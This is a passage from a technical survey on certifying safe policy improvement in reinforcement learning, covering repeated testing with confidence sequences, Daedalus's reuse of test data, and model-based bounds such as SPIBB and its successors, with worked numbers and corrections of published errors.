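Cho and colleagues use such a test in their method for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as a patient's estimated risk, is above a cutoff. The method searches with 20% of the data, which it uses to estimate how likely each cutoff is to pass. It starts a short list with the most promising cutoff. It then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, beginning with those most correlated with the first, and adds each one only if the whole list is still predicted to pass. The joint test uses the other 80% and finds its margin by simulating correlated normal errors. Finally, the method releases the passing cutoff with the highest estimated gain on all the data.

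The researchers compared this method with the single-candidate procedure of Thomas and colleagues, adapted to test the difference from the baseline. At δ = 0.05, the new method passed the test more than twice as often as the t-test version of that procedure on two synthetic problems. On data from a French trial of job-search counselling, it passed 50% more often. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality never found an improvement, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline.

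Testing several cutoffs explains only part of this gain. A version of the new method that tests a single cutoff also more than doubled the pass rate on the synthetic problems. Both versions use a more precise estimator, which uses a model of the outcomes to reduce variance. Testing a short list of cutoffs helped most on the synthetic problem where the treatment had no effect on most people and a search on a fifth of the data could therefore easily pick the wrong cutoff.

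In the simulation where every change did harm, all the tested methods kept their error rates below δ for values of δ from 0.01 to 0.2. However, the guarantee is only asymptotic, and the paper gives the sample size for this check as 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in a caption. The joint test also relies on the normal approximation, which is weak for rare harms.

### Which repair to use

Testing candidates in a fixed order is the best choice when one setting controls how far a candidate departs from the baseline and harm is known to rise with that departure. Such settings include the share of a new policy in a mixture with the old one and the cutoff for a risky treatment. The grid of values should be fairly coarse if each value needs its own test episodes.

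If the candidates have no natural order, the user should normally split the data and test one candidate, chosen to pass comfortably. If the search can't distinguish between a few good candidates and there are at least about 1,000 episodes, testing a short list of about five is worthwhile despite the wider margin it requires. Holm's method with an exact test is valid for any sample size and any correlation between the candidates' results. The joint test is more powerful for closely related candidates, but it requires a large sample and a harm that isn't rare.

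A union bound on all the data makes sense when the list of candidate policies is short from the start and no search is needed. The user has to choose the correction for multiple candidates, like the inequality, before seeing any test results.

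## Testing repeatedly as data arrive

A user who plans a single test has to guess how many episodes it will need. Cook, Mishler and Ramdas (2023), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, describe the same problem in drug trials. If the company plans too many patients, it needlessly delays the public's access to an effective treatment, and if it plans too few, the trial may end without an answer. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the user repeats it whenever new episodes arrive and releases the policy as soon as it passes, even if there is only one candidate.

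### How repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a policy's expected cost is just over the limit. Each day the user collects the same number of new test episodes, and each evening tests the policy on all the episodes so far at δ = 0.05. Under the normal approximation, the policy passes the first test 5% of the time. It passes at least one of the first two tests about 8% of the time, at least one of the first ten about 17%, and at least one of the 365 tests in a year about 37%. These figures don't depend on the number of episodes per day.

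The chance of error grows slowly because successive tests share most of their episodes, but Cook and colleagues point out that it tends to 1 if testing continues forever. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations grow like $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, so they eventually exceed any fixed threshold, including the test's 1.64. Testing each day's episodes separately is worse, because the policy then has a better than even chance of passing within two weeks.

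*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a seemingly harmless form of repeated testing. A planned test is inconclusive but the candidate seems promising, so the user collects more data and tests again. The final sample size now depends on the data, so the stated confidence no longer holds. If the user always doubles the sample after an inconclusive first test, the error probability is 8%, as for two looks.

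### Splitting δ over the looks

A user who knows the number of looks in advance can apply the union bound to them, as with a list of candidates. For $k$ looks, each test gets δ/k. The rest of this comparison uses two-sided 95% intervals with Hoeffding's margin, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Two looks widen it by 9%, three by 14%, and 365 by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 365/0.05)}{\ln(2/0.05)}} - 1 \approx 61\%.$$

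If testing has no fixed end, the user can split δ among the tests, for example by giving the $k$-th test $\delta/(k(k+1))$. The first test then gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. With one test a day, the margin is 9% wider on the first day than it would be for a single test, and 105% wider on day 365.

Testing less often keeps the margin narrower. A user who tests only when the number of episodes has doubled makes nine tests in a year, on days 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Splitting the allowed error probability equally across nine tests widens the margin by 26%. But the user may have to wait months for the next test.

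Clinical trials often use group-sequential designs, which plan a handful of looks at the data and account for the correlation between their results. Under the normal approximation, a single two-sided test at 95% confidence needs a margin of 1.96 standard errors. With five equally spaced looks, the margin rises to 2.58 under the union bound, but only to 2.41 if the design accounts for the correlation and uses the same threshold at every look. Another common design is very strict at the early looks and needs a margin of only 2.04 at the last. These designs suit a user with a fixed timetable and a large sample. Their usual thresholds depend on the normal approximation, so they have the same weakness for rare harms as the t-test.

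### Betting against the claim that the policy is unsafe

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true value. It therefore allows the data to be tested any number of times, without a schedule fixed in advance. The simplest way to construct one is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the policy is unsafe.

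The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each test episode, she chooses a stake $\lambda$, and after the episode she multiplies her wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(C_{\max} - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of the episode, between 0 and 1. She gains when the cost is below the limit and loses when it is above. The stake can be anything from 0 to $1/(1-C_{\max})$, so her wealth never becomes negative. She can base it on all the earlier episodes but not on the coming one.

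If the policy is unsafe, $C_{\max} - c_i$ is negative on average. Every bet then lowers her expected wealth or, if she stakes nothing, leaves it unchanged. Her expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1, whatever her strategy. Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on the error:

$$\Pr\big(\text{her wealth ever reaches } 1/\delta\big) \le \delta.$$

To see why, suppose she stops betting once her wealth reaches 1/δ. If this happens with probability $p$, her expected wealth is at least $p/\delta$. That expectation can't exceed 1, so $p$ is at most δ. The user can therefore check her wealth after every episode and release the policy once she has 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05.

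In the running example, the limit is 0.08. If the candidate's true violation rate is 0.04, the best stake is about 0.54. This stake raises her wealth by 4.3% after each episode without a violation and halves it after each violation. If violations occur at exactly the expected rate, her wealth reaches 20 after about 228 episodes.

But she doesn't know the rate, so she can divide her starting money equally among five bets, each with the best stake for a violation rate of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% or 6%. Her total is always at least a fifth of what she would have if she had put all the money on the best of them. For her total to reach 20 times her starting money, that bet has to multiply its share by at most 100. This takes about 351 episodes, a modest increase over what she would need if she knew the rate.

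The clean-record rule from the section on confidence levels is an extreme case of betting, in which the gambler stakes the maximum every time. A single violation ruins her, but 36 episodes without one are enough to bring her money to 20. The clean-record rule requires the same 36 episodes for a limit of 8%, so a user who insists on a clean record from the start can check it after every episode without needing more episodes.

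The user can get an interval instead of a yes-or-no answer by imagining the same game for every possible value of the expected cost and keeping the values for which the gambler's wealth hasn't reached 1/δ. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) prove that the user can also keep the tightest bound reached so far, even if later episodes would loosen it. They build on a 2020 paper by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that developed betting strategies for averages of data between 0 and 1.

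Betting also gives a valid interval when the data are tested only once, but the interval depends on the order of the episodes. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest averaging the wealth over several random orders to reduce this effect. Even so, Gaffke's interval was shorter in Abraham's comparison of small samples, so betting is mainly useful for repeated testing.

### How wide a confidence sequence is

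Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, divide the starting money among infinitely many bets, with shares that follow a normal distribution. The wealth then has a simple formula, called a normal mixture. For costs between 0 and 1, it gives a two-sided margin after $n$ episodes of

$$w_n = \frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{(n+r)\,\ln\frac{n+r}{\delta^2 r}}.$$

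The user chooses $r$ in advance so that the margin is tightest, relative to that of a single look, at a planned sample size. At δ = 0.05, the best $r$ is the planned size divided by 8.2. The margin is then 12% wider than Hoeffding's at the planned size. Compared with Hoeffding's at the same sample size, it is 20% wider at twelve times the planned size and 31% wider at a hundred times. The gap grows faster below the planned size, reaching 41% at a tenth of it, so Howard and colleagues advise users who are unsure of their sample size to plan for a small one.

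The table compares methods for a user who looks at the data every day, with the sequence tuned to day 30. It shows how much wider each margin is than Hoeffding's margin for a single look planned for that day.

| Method | Day 30 | Day 365 | Looks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of δ | 61% | 61% | 365, planned |
| Shares of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ | 69% | 105% | one a day, for ever |
| Normal mixture | 12% | 20% | any number, at any time |
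| Iterated-logarithm bound, 100 episodes a day | 53% | 57% | any number, at any time |

The union bound widens the margin by 0% with one planned look and 9% with two, compared with at least 12% for the mixture. With three or more planned looks, the mixture gives the narrower margin at the planned sample size.

The same holds for rewards in the running example, where the test is one-sided. Suppose the user collects 1,000 episodes by day 30 and 12,000 by day 365. On day 30, a single look gives a reward of 0.564 and the mixture gives 0.549, while an equal split over 365 looks leaves the user with the baseline's 0.500. On day 365, the rewards are 0.646 for a single look, 0.639 for the mixture and 0.622 for the equal split.

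In return, the user can stop early or continue past the planned number of episodes. If estimates equal the true values, a candidate with a violation rate of 2% passes after about 540 episodes instead of the planned 1,000. A candidate with a rate of 5% fails a single test at 1,000 episodes, which the user cannot validly extend, but passes with the mixture after about 2,180.

The last row of the table uses a bound with a different growth rate. The mixture's margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains, no confidence sequence can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$. Howard and colleagues reach this rate by dividing time into periods, each a fixed multiple longer than the one before, and giving the periods shares of δ that form a convergent series. The number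 of periods grows only with $\ln n$, so the correction grows with $\ln\ln n$. For data with the same tails as a standard normal distribution, their two-sided margin is

$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}},$$

and for costs between 0 and 1 it is half as large.

The faster rate hardly matters in practice. This bound becomes narrower than a mixture tuned to 3,000 episodes only after about 370 million episodes. The comparison is a little unfair to this bound, which isn't tuned to 3,000. But when Howard and colleagues tuned both kinds of bound to the same sample size, the mixture was still narrower over about three orders of magnitude. They note that few online experiments run for more than a hundred times their minimum length. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) also describes iterated-logarithm bounds as mostly of theoretical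 interest, because they tend to be wider at sample sizes users can reach.

A user can gain much more by using the variance of the data, which the normal mixture and Hoeffding's margin both ignore. For a candidate with a 4% violation rate, the one-sided mixture tuned to 1,000 episodes needs about 1,200 episodes, whereas the gambler with five bets needed 351. Adaptive betting uses the variance automatically, since the gambler raises her stakes when the costs vary little. However, *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) points out that betting tightens the constants in the margin but can't beat the iterated-logarithm rate in the long run.

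### Watching a candidate without running it

The gambler can also bet on importance-weighted data from the baseline. To show that a candidate's expected return exceeds $J_{\min}$, she multiplies her wealth by $1 + \lambda(\rho_i R_i - J_{\min})$ after each episode, where $\rho_i$ is the importance weight and $R_i$ the return. If returns can't be negative, a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/J_{\min}$ keeps her wealth nonnegative, however large the weights. This lower bound therefore doesn't need the cap on weighted returns that empirical Bernstein required. Very large weights still slow her down, because most episodes then have weights near zero, and she loses a little on each of them between the rare large ones.

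Karampatziakis and colleagues developed such sequences for problems with one decision per episode. Their gambler places a second bet on the weights, whose average is known to be 1. In simulations with 1,000 distributions, the error rate with both bets approached the permitted 5% from below. Without the second bet, the intervals contained the true value more often than necessary, so they were wider than needed.

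They used the method for what they call gated deployment. The baseline keeps running while the user watches a confidence sequence for the difference between the candidate and the baseline. The user releases the candidate if the whole interval rises above zero and discards it if the whole interval falls below zero. In their experiment, the policies labelled handwritten digits and earned 1 for each correct label. The candidate was right about 17 percentage points more often. At δ = 0.01, reaching a decision took an average of 657 records from the baseline over five runs.

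A trial that ran both policies needed 440 records, 220 from each. The off-policy sequence needed about 50% more data but exposed nobody to an uncertified policy. If the candidate had been worse, the trial would still have used it for 220 decisions. The extra 50% is a much smaller penalty than in the advertising simulation, where the test needed two million episodes. The digits task has one step instead of up to 20, and its improvement was large.

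A model that predicts the rewards can tighten the sequence. In the same digits task, it greatly improved the lower bound but somewhat worsened the upper one. Splitting the starting money between a gambler who uses the model and one who doesn't gave a lower bound nearly as good as with the model and an upper bound nearly as good as without it. The basic method processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds, while a slightly tighter version took almost three hours. Karampatziakis and colleagues have no formula for the width of their intervals, so a user can't calculate in advance how many records a decision will need.

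Their method also requires a known upper limit on the importance weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues removed this requirement and made the width depend on the observed variance. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for the treatment are then 5, so a margin based on the largest weight, 1,000, would be needlessly wide. Their sequences also remain valid if the policy that collects the data changes as it learns. Cook and colleagues built valid sequences for experiments that shift patients between a treatment and a control as results come in, and these were considerably narrower than earlier ones for that setting.

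### A new candidate needs its own share of δ

A confidence sequence allows any number of looks at the data, but only for one policy. If the user retrains the candidate each month, each version needs a new confidence sequence, which can fail with probability δ. To keep the total failure probability for a year at δ, the user can give each of the twelve versions δ/12, which makes the one-sided mixture margin 31% wider at the planned sample size. If the retraining has no fixed end, the user can give the $j$-th version $\delta/(j(j+1))$.

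As with a single test, each game can include only episodes that played no part in producing the candidate.

In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on recorded data and tested it, repeating both steps until a policy passed. On Mountain Car, they ran up to ten rounds, each using 20 new episodes for training and 280 for a test at δ = 0.05. Fresh test data prevent the search from exploiting old test results, but each round still allows the full error probability δ. If ten successive policies were all just below the baseline and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. Radi and colleagues also used bootstrap bounds, which are only approximate. Their guarantee applies to each test, and they don't claim one for the whole loop.

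### Daedalus and the reuse of test data

Thomas and colleagues faced both problems in Daedalus, the repeated version of their policy-improvement method. Daedalus keeps a list of policies that have passed the safety test, which at first contains only the baseline. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the policy on the list with the highest predicted return for a fixed number of episodes.
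2. It adds a fifth of these episodes to the search data and the rest to the test data.
3. It searches for a new candidate and tests it at the full δ.
4. If the candidate passes and its predicted return is higher than that of every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and deletes all the test data.

The probability that any one round adds an unsafe policy is at most δ. Over $k$ rounds, the limit rises to $\min(1, k\delta)$. The published paper mistakenly gives it as $\min(1, 2\delta)$, which does not depend on the number of rounds. Thomas (2017) corrects this in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, and the correct form had already appeared in his dissertation.

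$k$ counts all the tests, including the failed ones, so a user who releases only two policies after 20 tests can't use 2δ as the limit. At δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% for ten tests. For 20 tests it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the limit may not be tight. He leaves open whether $1-(1-\delta)^k$, which is 40% for ten tests, also holds when the tests depend on shared search data.

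Whether a guarantee for each round is enough depends on what a bad release would do. An advertiser can notice a drop in clicks and go back to the old policy, so a 5% risk per round may be acceptable. If a single unsafe release would cause lasting harm, the user needs to limit the total risk across rounds by dividing δ among them.

A procedure that deletes its test data after each release starts the next test with only one round's episodes. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the data. Keeping them makes later improvements easier to certify, but the proof no longer holds. The first test set helps determine whether the first candidate passes, and therefore which policy collects the next episodes. The search uses those episodes to find the second candidate, which the procedure then tests partly on the first test set. The test data have therefore influenced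 the choice of the policy they are used to test. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to predict which policy on the list is best. The guarantee for each round holds only until the first release. Before then, the baseline collects all the episodes regardless of the test results.

Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is small and that their strict bound is conservative enough to outweigh it. The low error rate on Mountain Car mentioned earlier is consistent with this, since it comes from runs of Daedalus2 with about 18 tests each. However, the argument depends on the bound's actual error rate being lower than δ. The exact binomial bound and Gaffke's bound have error rates closer to δ, so they leave less room for a bias of unknown size.

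A user can limit the bias by giving the search only each candidate's pass or fail result. Ten rounds have at most $2^{10}$ possible sequences of results, and for each sequence the candidates are independent of the test data. A union bound over about a thousand candidates then covers all ten rounds and makes Hoeffding's margin 82% wider than for a single test. By the tenth round, the test set is ten times as large as after the first, which shrinks the margin by 68% and more than makes up for the correction.

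## Certificates built on a learned model of the environment

The tests so far accept or reject a candidate as a whole. Suppose a hospital has thousands of records of one common dosing decision and only a handful of each rarer one. If a candidate changes all of these decisions, uncertainty about the rare ones can make it fail, and the hospital loses the change to the common decision that its data support. A certificate based on a learned model can keep that change because it measures uncertainty separately for each decision. The methods in this section put a guaranteed error region around a single learned model, whereas the bootstrap estimated model error only from the disagreement among refitted models.

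### From counts to an error region

These methods need finitely many states and actions, and they assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the baseline took an action 400 times in some state, and 300 of those visits led to the same next state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.75. Estimating every transition this way gives a model in which the expected return of any policy can be calculated. The return is discounted, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ steps.

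Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in their 2016 paper *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a region that contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities, $\hat P$ the estimated ones, and $N(s,a)$ the number of recorded visits to a state-action pair, meaning the times the baseline took action $a$ in state $s$. The region contains every model that satisfies, for all pairs at once,

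$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The logarithm contains two union bounds. The factor $|S|\,|A|$ covers all the state-action pairs. The factor $2^{|S|}$ appears because the left-hand side is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and $|S|$ states form $2^{|S|}$ sets.

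A policy that does well in every model in the region also does well in the true environment, with the same confidence. The remaining problem is comparing it with the baseline, whose return is also uncertain.

### A pessimistic candidate against an optimistic baseline

An obvious test accepts a candidate only if its return in the worst model in the region is higher than the baseline's return in the best one. This test is safe, but Petrik and colleagues show that it rejects real improvements. In their example, the candidate earns 1 in the first step, where the model is exact, and the baseline earns 0. Both policies then reach a second state, where they take the same action and get the same further reward. From the data, we know only that this reward lies between −10 and 10.

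The candidate is better than the baseline by 1 in every model, but it fails the test because the test compares its worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10. Even the baseline would fail this test against itself, since its worst case is −10 and its best case is 10.

The repair is to compare both policies in the same model. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy in model $M$, $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $\Xi$ for the error region. The user then looks for the policy that solves

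$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M\in\Xi}\big(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_0)\big).$$

Petrik and colleagues call this minimising the robust regret against the baseline. In the example, the shared uncertainty cancels, and the candidate's guaranteed gain is 1. The baseline's guaranteed gain is always zero, so the best policy's is never negative.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the region contains two models, and switching to action A gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, while switching to action B does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gains ½ on average in both models.

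The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes the transitions following the baseline's own actions are known exactly. This is plausible when the baseline collected the data, because its usual actions then appear most often in the records. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline even with little data, whereas a policy that trusted the model could do much worse than the baseline.

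The approximation fails when the baseline tries every action in every state. The method then counts every error as zero and treats the model as exact.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the search over models with a simple rule. The method, SPIBB for short, works as follows:

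1. It counts the visits to every state-action pair and estimates the model.
2. It marks the pairs with fewer than $N$ visits, where $N$ is a threshold that the user chooses.
3. For a marked pair, the new policy must choose the action exactly as often as the baseline does.
4. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value, and repeats the calculation until the policy stops changing.

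Here, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with one state and four actions. They also describe a relaxed variant that may choose a marked action less often than the baseline does, but never more often.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 10% | 10% | 0% |
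| 2 | 2 | yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average estimated value in this state is 2.6 under the baseline, 3.0 under SPIBB and 3.2 under the relaxed variant. An ordinary learner would always choose action 4 and expect 4.0. The more cautious policies give up the difference if the estimate for action 4 is right, but they offer protection if it is a fluke.

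### The number of visits the theorem requires

Let $V_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value that an expected return can have, and $\hat J$ the expected return in the learned model. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)\big).$$

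The first term is the margin of error, and the second offsets it with the gain that the model predicts. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the transition probabilities can shift a policy's return by up to $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, since errors add up over the horizon. The margin allows for a shift of this size in the returns of both policies. The extra 2 in the logarithm covers errors in the estimated rewards. The relaxed variant has no such theorem.

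The theorem requires no minimum number of visits to the marked pairs, because the two policies act the same way there. The proof treats each run of copied actions as one long action. If the baseline collected the data, the data directly record the results of each long action.

Solving for the threshold that gives a margin $w$, before crediting any predicted gain, yields

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{w^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

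Take 25 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95. The logarithm is then $\ln 4000 + 25\ln 2 = 8.3 + 17.3 = 25.6$, so two thirds of it comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$. For a margin of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the threshold is

$$32 \times 100 \times 400 \times 25.6 \approx 32.8\ \text{million}$$

visits to every pair at which the policy is to change. If all 100 pairs were equally common, this would take 3.3 billion recorded steps.

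Papers define the constants differently. If returns run from $-V_{\max}$ to $V_{\max}$, a tenth of the full range is $0.2V_{\max}$, and the threshold drops to 8.2 million. Some formulas have an 8 in place of the 32, which comes from an earlier theorem that requires enough visits to every pair. The proof for SPIBB doubles the margin, which quadruples $N$. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the doubling is unnecessary but haven't proved it. If they are right, and the tenth refers to the full range, about two million visits per pair would be enough.

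The threshold depends much less on the confidence level than on the discount factor. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the threshold by 42%, while raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25 if $V_{\max}$ stays the same.

Counting the predicted gain toward the guarantee helps only if the gain is large. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 25-state grid where reaching the goal earns 1, the baseline's expected return is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6, so the predicted gain should be at most about 0.2. To certify that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, the margin cannot exceed the predicted gain, which takes 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair.

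### What a practical threshold certifies

The experiments used thresholds between about 5 and 20. The table shows what the theorem gives for thresholds in this range in the 25-state example, before the predicted gain is included.

| Threshold $N$ | Certified maximum shortfall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 $V_{\max}$ |
| 20 | 128 $V_{\max}$ |
| 1,000 | 18 $V_{\max}$ |
| 82,000 | 2 $V_{\max}$ |
| 8.2 million | 0.2 $V_{\max}$ |
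| 32.8 million | 0.1 $V_{\max}$ |

The values of two policies differ by at most $2V_{\max}$, so with a threshold below about 82,000, any policy meets the bound and the bound gives no guarantee. If a state-action pair has 12 visits or fewer, its error region includes every possible set of transition probabilities. SPIBB with $N = 10$ is still a cautious learning method, but reporting δ = 0.05 with it does not certify the policy.

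The caution works in simulations. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 data sets for each setting on the grid and averaged the worst 1% of runs. By this measure, an ordinary learner was often far worse than the baseline, sometimes even with very large data sets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that the data contain them only once or twice. The relaxed variant stayed above the baseline. SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only with a low threshold and data sets of 10 episodes. With a threshold of 20, it was safe and came close to the best policy on large data sets.

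On the same grid, the worst-case approach produced policies that ignored the goal and stayed in the middle, where the data were most plentiful and the model error smallest. Its safety test rejected every candidate.

The performance lost by copying the baseline depends on how good the baseline is. On random problems with 50 states and a poor baseline, SPIBB was too conservative with small data sets, and the ordinary learner performed better and was also safe. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided bad runs.

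The researchers also built a neural-network version for a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. With thresholds of 8 or more, even the worst tenth of the 300 runs beat the baseline on average. The theorem assumes finitely many states and exact counts, so it doesn't cover this version.

These results are less reassuring for a user with a single data set. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* chose thresholds of 7 and 10 by trying several values on simulators where the true return of every policy can be calculated. Someone with only hospital records can't repeat that search, and a threshold that suits one environment may be too low for another.

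The same paper calculated the threshold that would certify a shortfall of at most 8 points on Wet Chicken, the river simulator from the section on confidence levels. It gives 1,832,114 visits per pair for δ = 0.05, but that number corresponds to δ = 0.95, and the correct one is about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unless the user had far more than ten million steps, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of guarantees. The threshold that performed best, 7 visits, would certify only that the shortfall is at most about 4,300 points, while the baseline scores about 30.

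### Soft-SPIBB and its failed assumption

SPIBB either copies the baseline at a state-action pair or lets the policy change freely there. Soft-SPIBB, a successor from the same group, allows some change everywhere. In each state, it multiplies the change in each action's probability by the error at that pair and requires the total to stay within a budget $\epsilon$. The policy can therefore change more where there are more data. Soft-SPIBB performed better than SPIBB in experiments, and its inventors claimed a safety guarantee.

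The guarantee assumed a limit on how fast uncertainty grows from one step to the next. On average, the error at the next state-action pair could be at most κ times the error at the current one, with κ below 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, this allows an increase of about 5%. Scholl and colleagues found a counterexample in which one state leads to $n$ others with equal probability. Each of these gets about $1/n$ of the visits, so its error is about $\sqrt n$ times as large. With two next states, the error grows by about 41%, which breaks the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71. They also searched random problems with discount factors above 0.6 and never found a baseline and data set for which the assumption held at every pair.

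Their repaired version also requires the new policy to choose, in every state, actions that are at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns recorded after each action. The shortfall is then at most $\epsilon\,G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability 1 − δ, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return of an episode. The method needs error bounds only for average returns instead of whole sets of transition probabilities, so the factor $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the logarithm. However, the returns used for each state-action pair must be independent, which rules out overlapping stretches of one long recording.

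The section on confidence levels compared this method's scores on Wet Chicken at different values of δ. With a budget of 0.01, the certificate guaranteed a return of at least 21.5, which is 8 points below the baseline's 29.5. With 100,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 30.4 using Hoeffding's inequality and 30.9 using empirical Bernstein. More data allow the method to make larger changes, but the certified return stays at the level the user set.

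DUIPI, the method that relies on normal approximations, certified higher performance. Its bound rose from 25.2 with 5,000 steps to 29.5 with 100,000 and 37.2 with 500,000, the last half a point below its actual score in the worst 1% of runs. It was the only method in the comparison to certify an improvement over the baseline, but its bound isn't a strict guarantee because it ignores correlations between errors at different state-action pairs.

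### Removing the exponential factor

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, kept SPIBB as it was and improved its theorem. They replace a transition with many possible next states by a chain of yes-or-no steps: does the process move to state 1, and if not, to state 2, and so on. Every policy has the same return in the new model. Each step has only two outcomes, so the factor $2^{|S|}$ becomes $2^2$, while the number of states rises to at most $|S|^2|A|$. The logarithm is now

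$$\ln\frac{8\,|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta},$$

which equals 14.3 in the example instead of 25.6. The user never has to build the chain, since it appears only in the proof. With 4 actions, the new bound is tighter for any environment with at least seven states.

A further improvement uses the exact distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, much as the exact binomial bound improved on Hoeffding's inequality. This version starts from a uniform prior on each probability, a choice discussed in the section on Bayesian certificates. The table gives the number of visits per pair needed for a margin of $0.1V_{\max}$ in the 25-state example.

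| Bound | Visits per pair |
|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 32.8 million |
| Yes-or-no steps | 18.3 million |
| Yes-or-no steps, exact distribution | 13.3 million |

The saving grows with the number of states, because the original requirement grows linearly and the new ones only logarithmically. Wienhöft and colleagues say the saving is a factor of 10 for around 100 states, although their formulas give about 5 for the simpler of the two bounds. They also say that more than 10 million visits per state-action pair at 100 states is infeasible in practice.

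In their experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues therefore started from a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the shortfall it certifies, and found the lower thresholds that certify the same shortfall under the new bounds. With the tightest bound, SPIBB began to improve on the grid baseline with about half as much data. They found similar reductions in data on Wet Chicken and on a problem with 376 states. The lower thresholds recover performance, but the guarantee they preserve is too weak to be useful.

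### Sharing data between similar situations

A user who knows something about the environment can save much more data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes the user knows which state-action pairs share the same transition probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. For example, a robot's motor may fail equally often in every position. The method adds up the visits to all the matching pairs and compares the total with the threshold.

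On the 25-state grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time in every cell. If we ignore the walls, all 100 state-action pairs could share their data. The 18.3 million visits would then cover the whole grid, whereas separate counts would require 1.83 billion. The guarantee is unchanged as long as the user is right that the probabilities are equal, because pooling then only merges repeated trials of the same experiment.

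Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. If the user knows the rewards and which transitions are possible, the method can calculate upper and lower limits on the return from each state that hold for any transition probabilities. These limits rule out some actions that the best policy would never take, so the user needs no data about them. They report that their techniques together reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude on their test problems.

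Petrik and colleagues similarly reduced what they had to estimate in a problem about buying and selling stored electricity. The physics of the battery is well known, so only the price movements were uncertain, and they had to estimate transitions for 10 price states instead of 1,000 state-action pairs.

### Limits on cost

The same error region can also be used to limit harm, because it describes the transitions and holds for any reward or cost calculated from them. Multi-Objective SPIBB, the method Satija and colleagues used on the hospital records, treats costs as negative rewards and requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every objective. If the user knows the reward and cost of each action in each state, all these guarantees can share one δ, so adding an objective doesn't require a wider error region.

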